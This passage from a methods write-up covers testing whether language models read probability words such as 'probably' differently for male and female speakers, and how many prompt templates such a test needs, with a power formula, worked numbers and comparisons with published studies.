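| Only the subject's gender changes | Model changes what it thinks the speaker meant | Change only if speakers use the word differently about men and women | Answer follows the model's estimate without any uncertainty word |
| Several Chinese expressions for one English word | Model departs from Chinese usage in a consistent direction | Model follows Chinese usage for each expression | Shift depends on the expression or instructions |
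| Examples of the speaker's past forecasts | Gap between genders may remain | Gap narrows | No consistent effect |

A test that uses the speaker's past forecasts is less conclusive than one that uses people's word choices, because good evidence about an individual might also reduce a prejudice. If the gap remained despite such evidence, that would point to bias, but if it disappeared, either cause would still be possible.

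More than one explanation can apply to the same shift. Suppose a model puts women's "probably" 5 points below men's in the original sentences and 4 points below in a broad set of new ones. Then 1 point of the original shift came from the choice of sentences. If the speakers' word choices imply that women's "probably" should be 1 point higher than men's, the remaining 4-point shift is in the wrong direction, and the model is 5 points from the correct difference.

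### How many templates a 5-point shift requires

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference when both conditions use the same questions. Applied to templates, it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest shift the experiment should detect, and ω is the standard deviation of the true shift across templates. The σ terms are the standard deviations of repeated answers to the same prompt for each speaker, and K is the number of repeats. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85.

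Suppose the numbers for each speaker vary between templates with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two speakers' numbers have a correlation of 0.5. Then ω is also 10. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 points and the model answers ten times, detecting a 5-point shift takes

n = 7.85 · (100 + 2.5 + 2.5) / 25 ≈ 33 templates.

These spreads are assumptions, and a small pilot should measure them for each model. The table shows how much the answer depends on ω, for one word and for 17 words with the strict correction for multiple tests.

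| Standard deviation of the shift between templates | Templates, one word | Templates, 17 words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 18 |
| 10 points | 33 | 62 |
| 15 points | 73 | 134 |

The smallest figure is slightly too low because the formula is less accurate with few templates. Holm's procedure, a less strict correction, would slightly reduce the figures for 17 words. The software described in *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to all comparisons between models, including those a researcher might otherwise leave out.

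Under the same assumptions, and without noise between repeats, comparing the sentences pair by pair across Tang and colleagues' ten habits could reliably detect a shift of about 9 points. The unpaired comparison they used needs a shift of about 12.5 points. They found almost no difference between "he" and "she", but they could have missed a real 5-point shift for some words.

Pairing also helped Petridis and colleagues study the extra inflation of negative words, which they couldn't firmly establish across models. When they compared each model with itself, they found that asking for an explanation reduced this extra inflation in 13 of 19 models (p = 0.006).

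More repeats are a poor substitute for more templates. The experiment would need 48 templates with one answer per prompt, 33 with 10 answers, and 32 with 100. Rewordings of a template don't count as new templates, because their answers tend to be correlated. Miller gives an example with 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while accounting for the groups gave 1.62.

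Some questions need larger samples. Testing whether the gender gap is 5 points larger among experts than among laypeople takes about 66 templates, because it compares two gaps, each with its own noise. If the difference is only 2.5 points, it takes about 264. Showing that a shift is smaller than 2 points in either direction takes about 225, even if the true shift is zero.

These numbers are manageable for models. An experiment limited to six words would need about 51 templates after the strict correction. With 60 templates in eight versions each, six words and ten repeats, each model would answer 28,800 prompts per language for each question. People are harder to recruit. If their answers have a standard deviation of 15 points and each person judges a word once, detecting a 5-point difference between English and Chinese readers would require about 142 people per language.
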